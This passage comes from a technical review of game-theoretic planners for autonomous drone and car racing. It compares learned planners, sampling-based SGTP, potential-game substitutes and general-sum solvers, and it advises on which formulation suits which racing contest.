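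When the simulation clock stopped during planning, the game planner won every race against a planner that predicted constant velocity. With the clock running, it still dominated when the faster drone had a speed limit of 2 metres per second, but lost its advantage at 3. Planning took about 60 milliseconds on average but occasionally more than 2 seconds, and during those longer delays the drone could run out of valid controls and drift off the track.

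Papuc and colleagues then trained neural networks to produce similar strategies in 3.5 milliseconds. The trained planner reliably beat the others at the higher speed and also did well in real flights. It beat the PATH-based planner even when computation time was not counted, although its training was meant to approximate the same equilibrium. The researchers suggest that training found better local solutions than PATH did. A planner can therefore be fast without a potential, but this method needs about three hours of training, and the main networks were trained for a particular track.

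*SGTP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) samples 128 control sequences for each car, simulates them in parallel and picks the best one that avoids collisions. It repeats this twice, with each car responding to the others' previous choices. Its cost rewards a car for blocking only when it is 1 to 8 metres ahead of a rival. Like RAPID's, it also rewards every car for staying close to the others, here within 8 metres, so the asymmetry in the interaction comes from the blocking term.

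In three-car simulations, SGTP won 40 of 42 races, all without a collision, and took 0.095 seconds per plan. However, its opponents' reference speeds were 10% lower, and a win meant making more progress than the others, not finishing ahead of them. A conventional racing controller won 39 races by this measure against slower copies of itself, but only one without a collision. SGTP's own planner without the competitive terms is a more useful comparison, and it won 21 races, 3 of them without a collision. The competitive terms therefore matter, but these results don't show whether the plans are close to an equilibrium.

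General solvers also have weaknesses in contests. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026) warn in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* that when opposed interests dominate, even a solver designed to move away from saddle points can settle at one that is not an equilibrium. In their miniature car races, they start two solvers from different guesses for every plan. A solver that starts from the previous plan may keep producing plans that squeeze between two cars instead of finding a way around them.

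### Choosing a formulation for a contest

If the cars only need room and none gains by obstructing another, the sum of their progress is already a potential, so no closeness term is needed. RAPID's substitute is reasonable when the planner mainly has to overtake opponents that do not defend, or when fast replanning matters more than predicting the opponent correctly. It is also acceptable when one designer controls all the cars and wants them to race closely. In each case, the weight c should be low enough that a leading car does not wait for the others.

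The substitute is a poor choice for a car defending against a capable rival, because it gives the rival's interest the wrong sign. For two cars with fixed roles, the engineer can look for a saddle function like the one for the pursuit. This can also work for three cars in a line if each interacts only with its neighbours. If the first car also tries to block the third, no such function exists, just as none exists for three agents that chase one another in a circle.

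A general-sum solver is then the safer choice. It is also needed if the cars may swap roles within the planning horizon, or if only the car behind has to avoid a collision. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) addresses the latter kind of problem. Its racing game gives each car different constraints, and its planner approximates an equilibrium by computing best responses in turn. In *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*, Zhu and Borrelli (2024) report that their solver succeeds significantly more often than PATH in open-loop car racing.

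If a general solver is too slow, the engineer can train a planner in advance, as Papuc and colleagues did, or learn a near-potential over a small set of driving styles. Training a new opponent specifically to beat the finished planner can expose weaknesses that a fixed set of opponents would miss, so it is worth doing before trusting either method.
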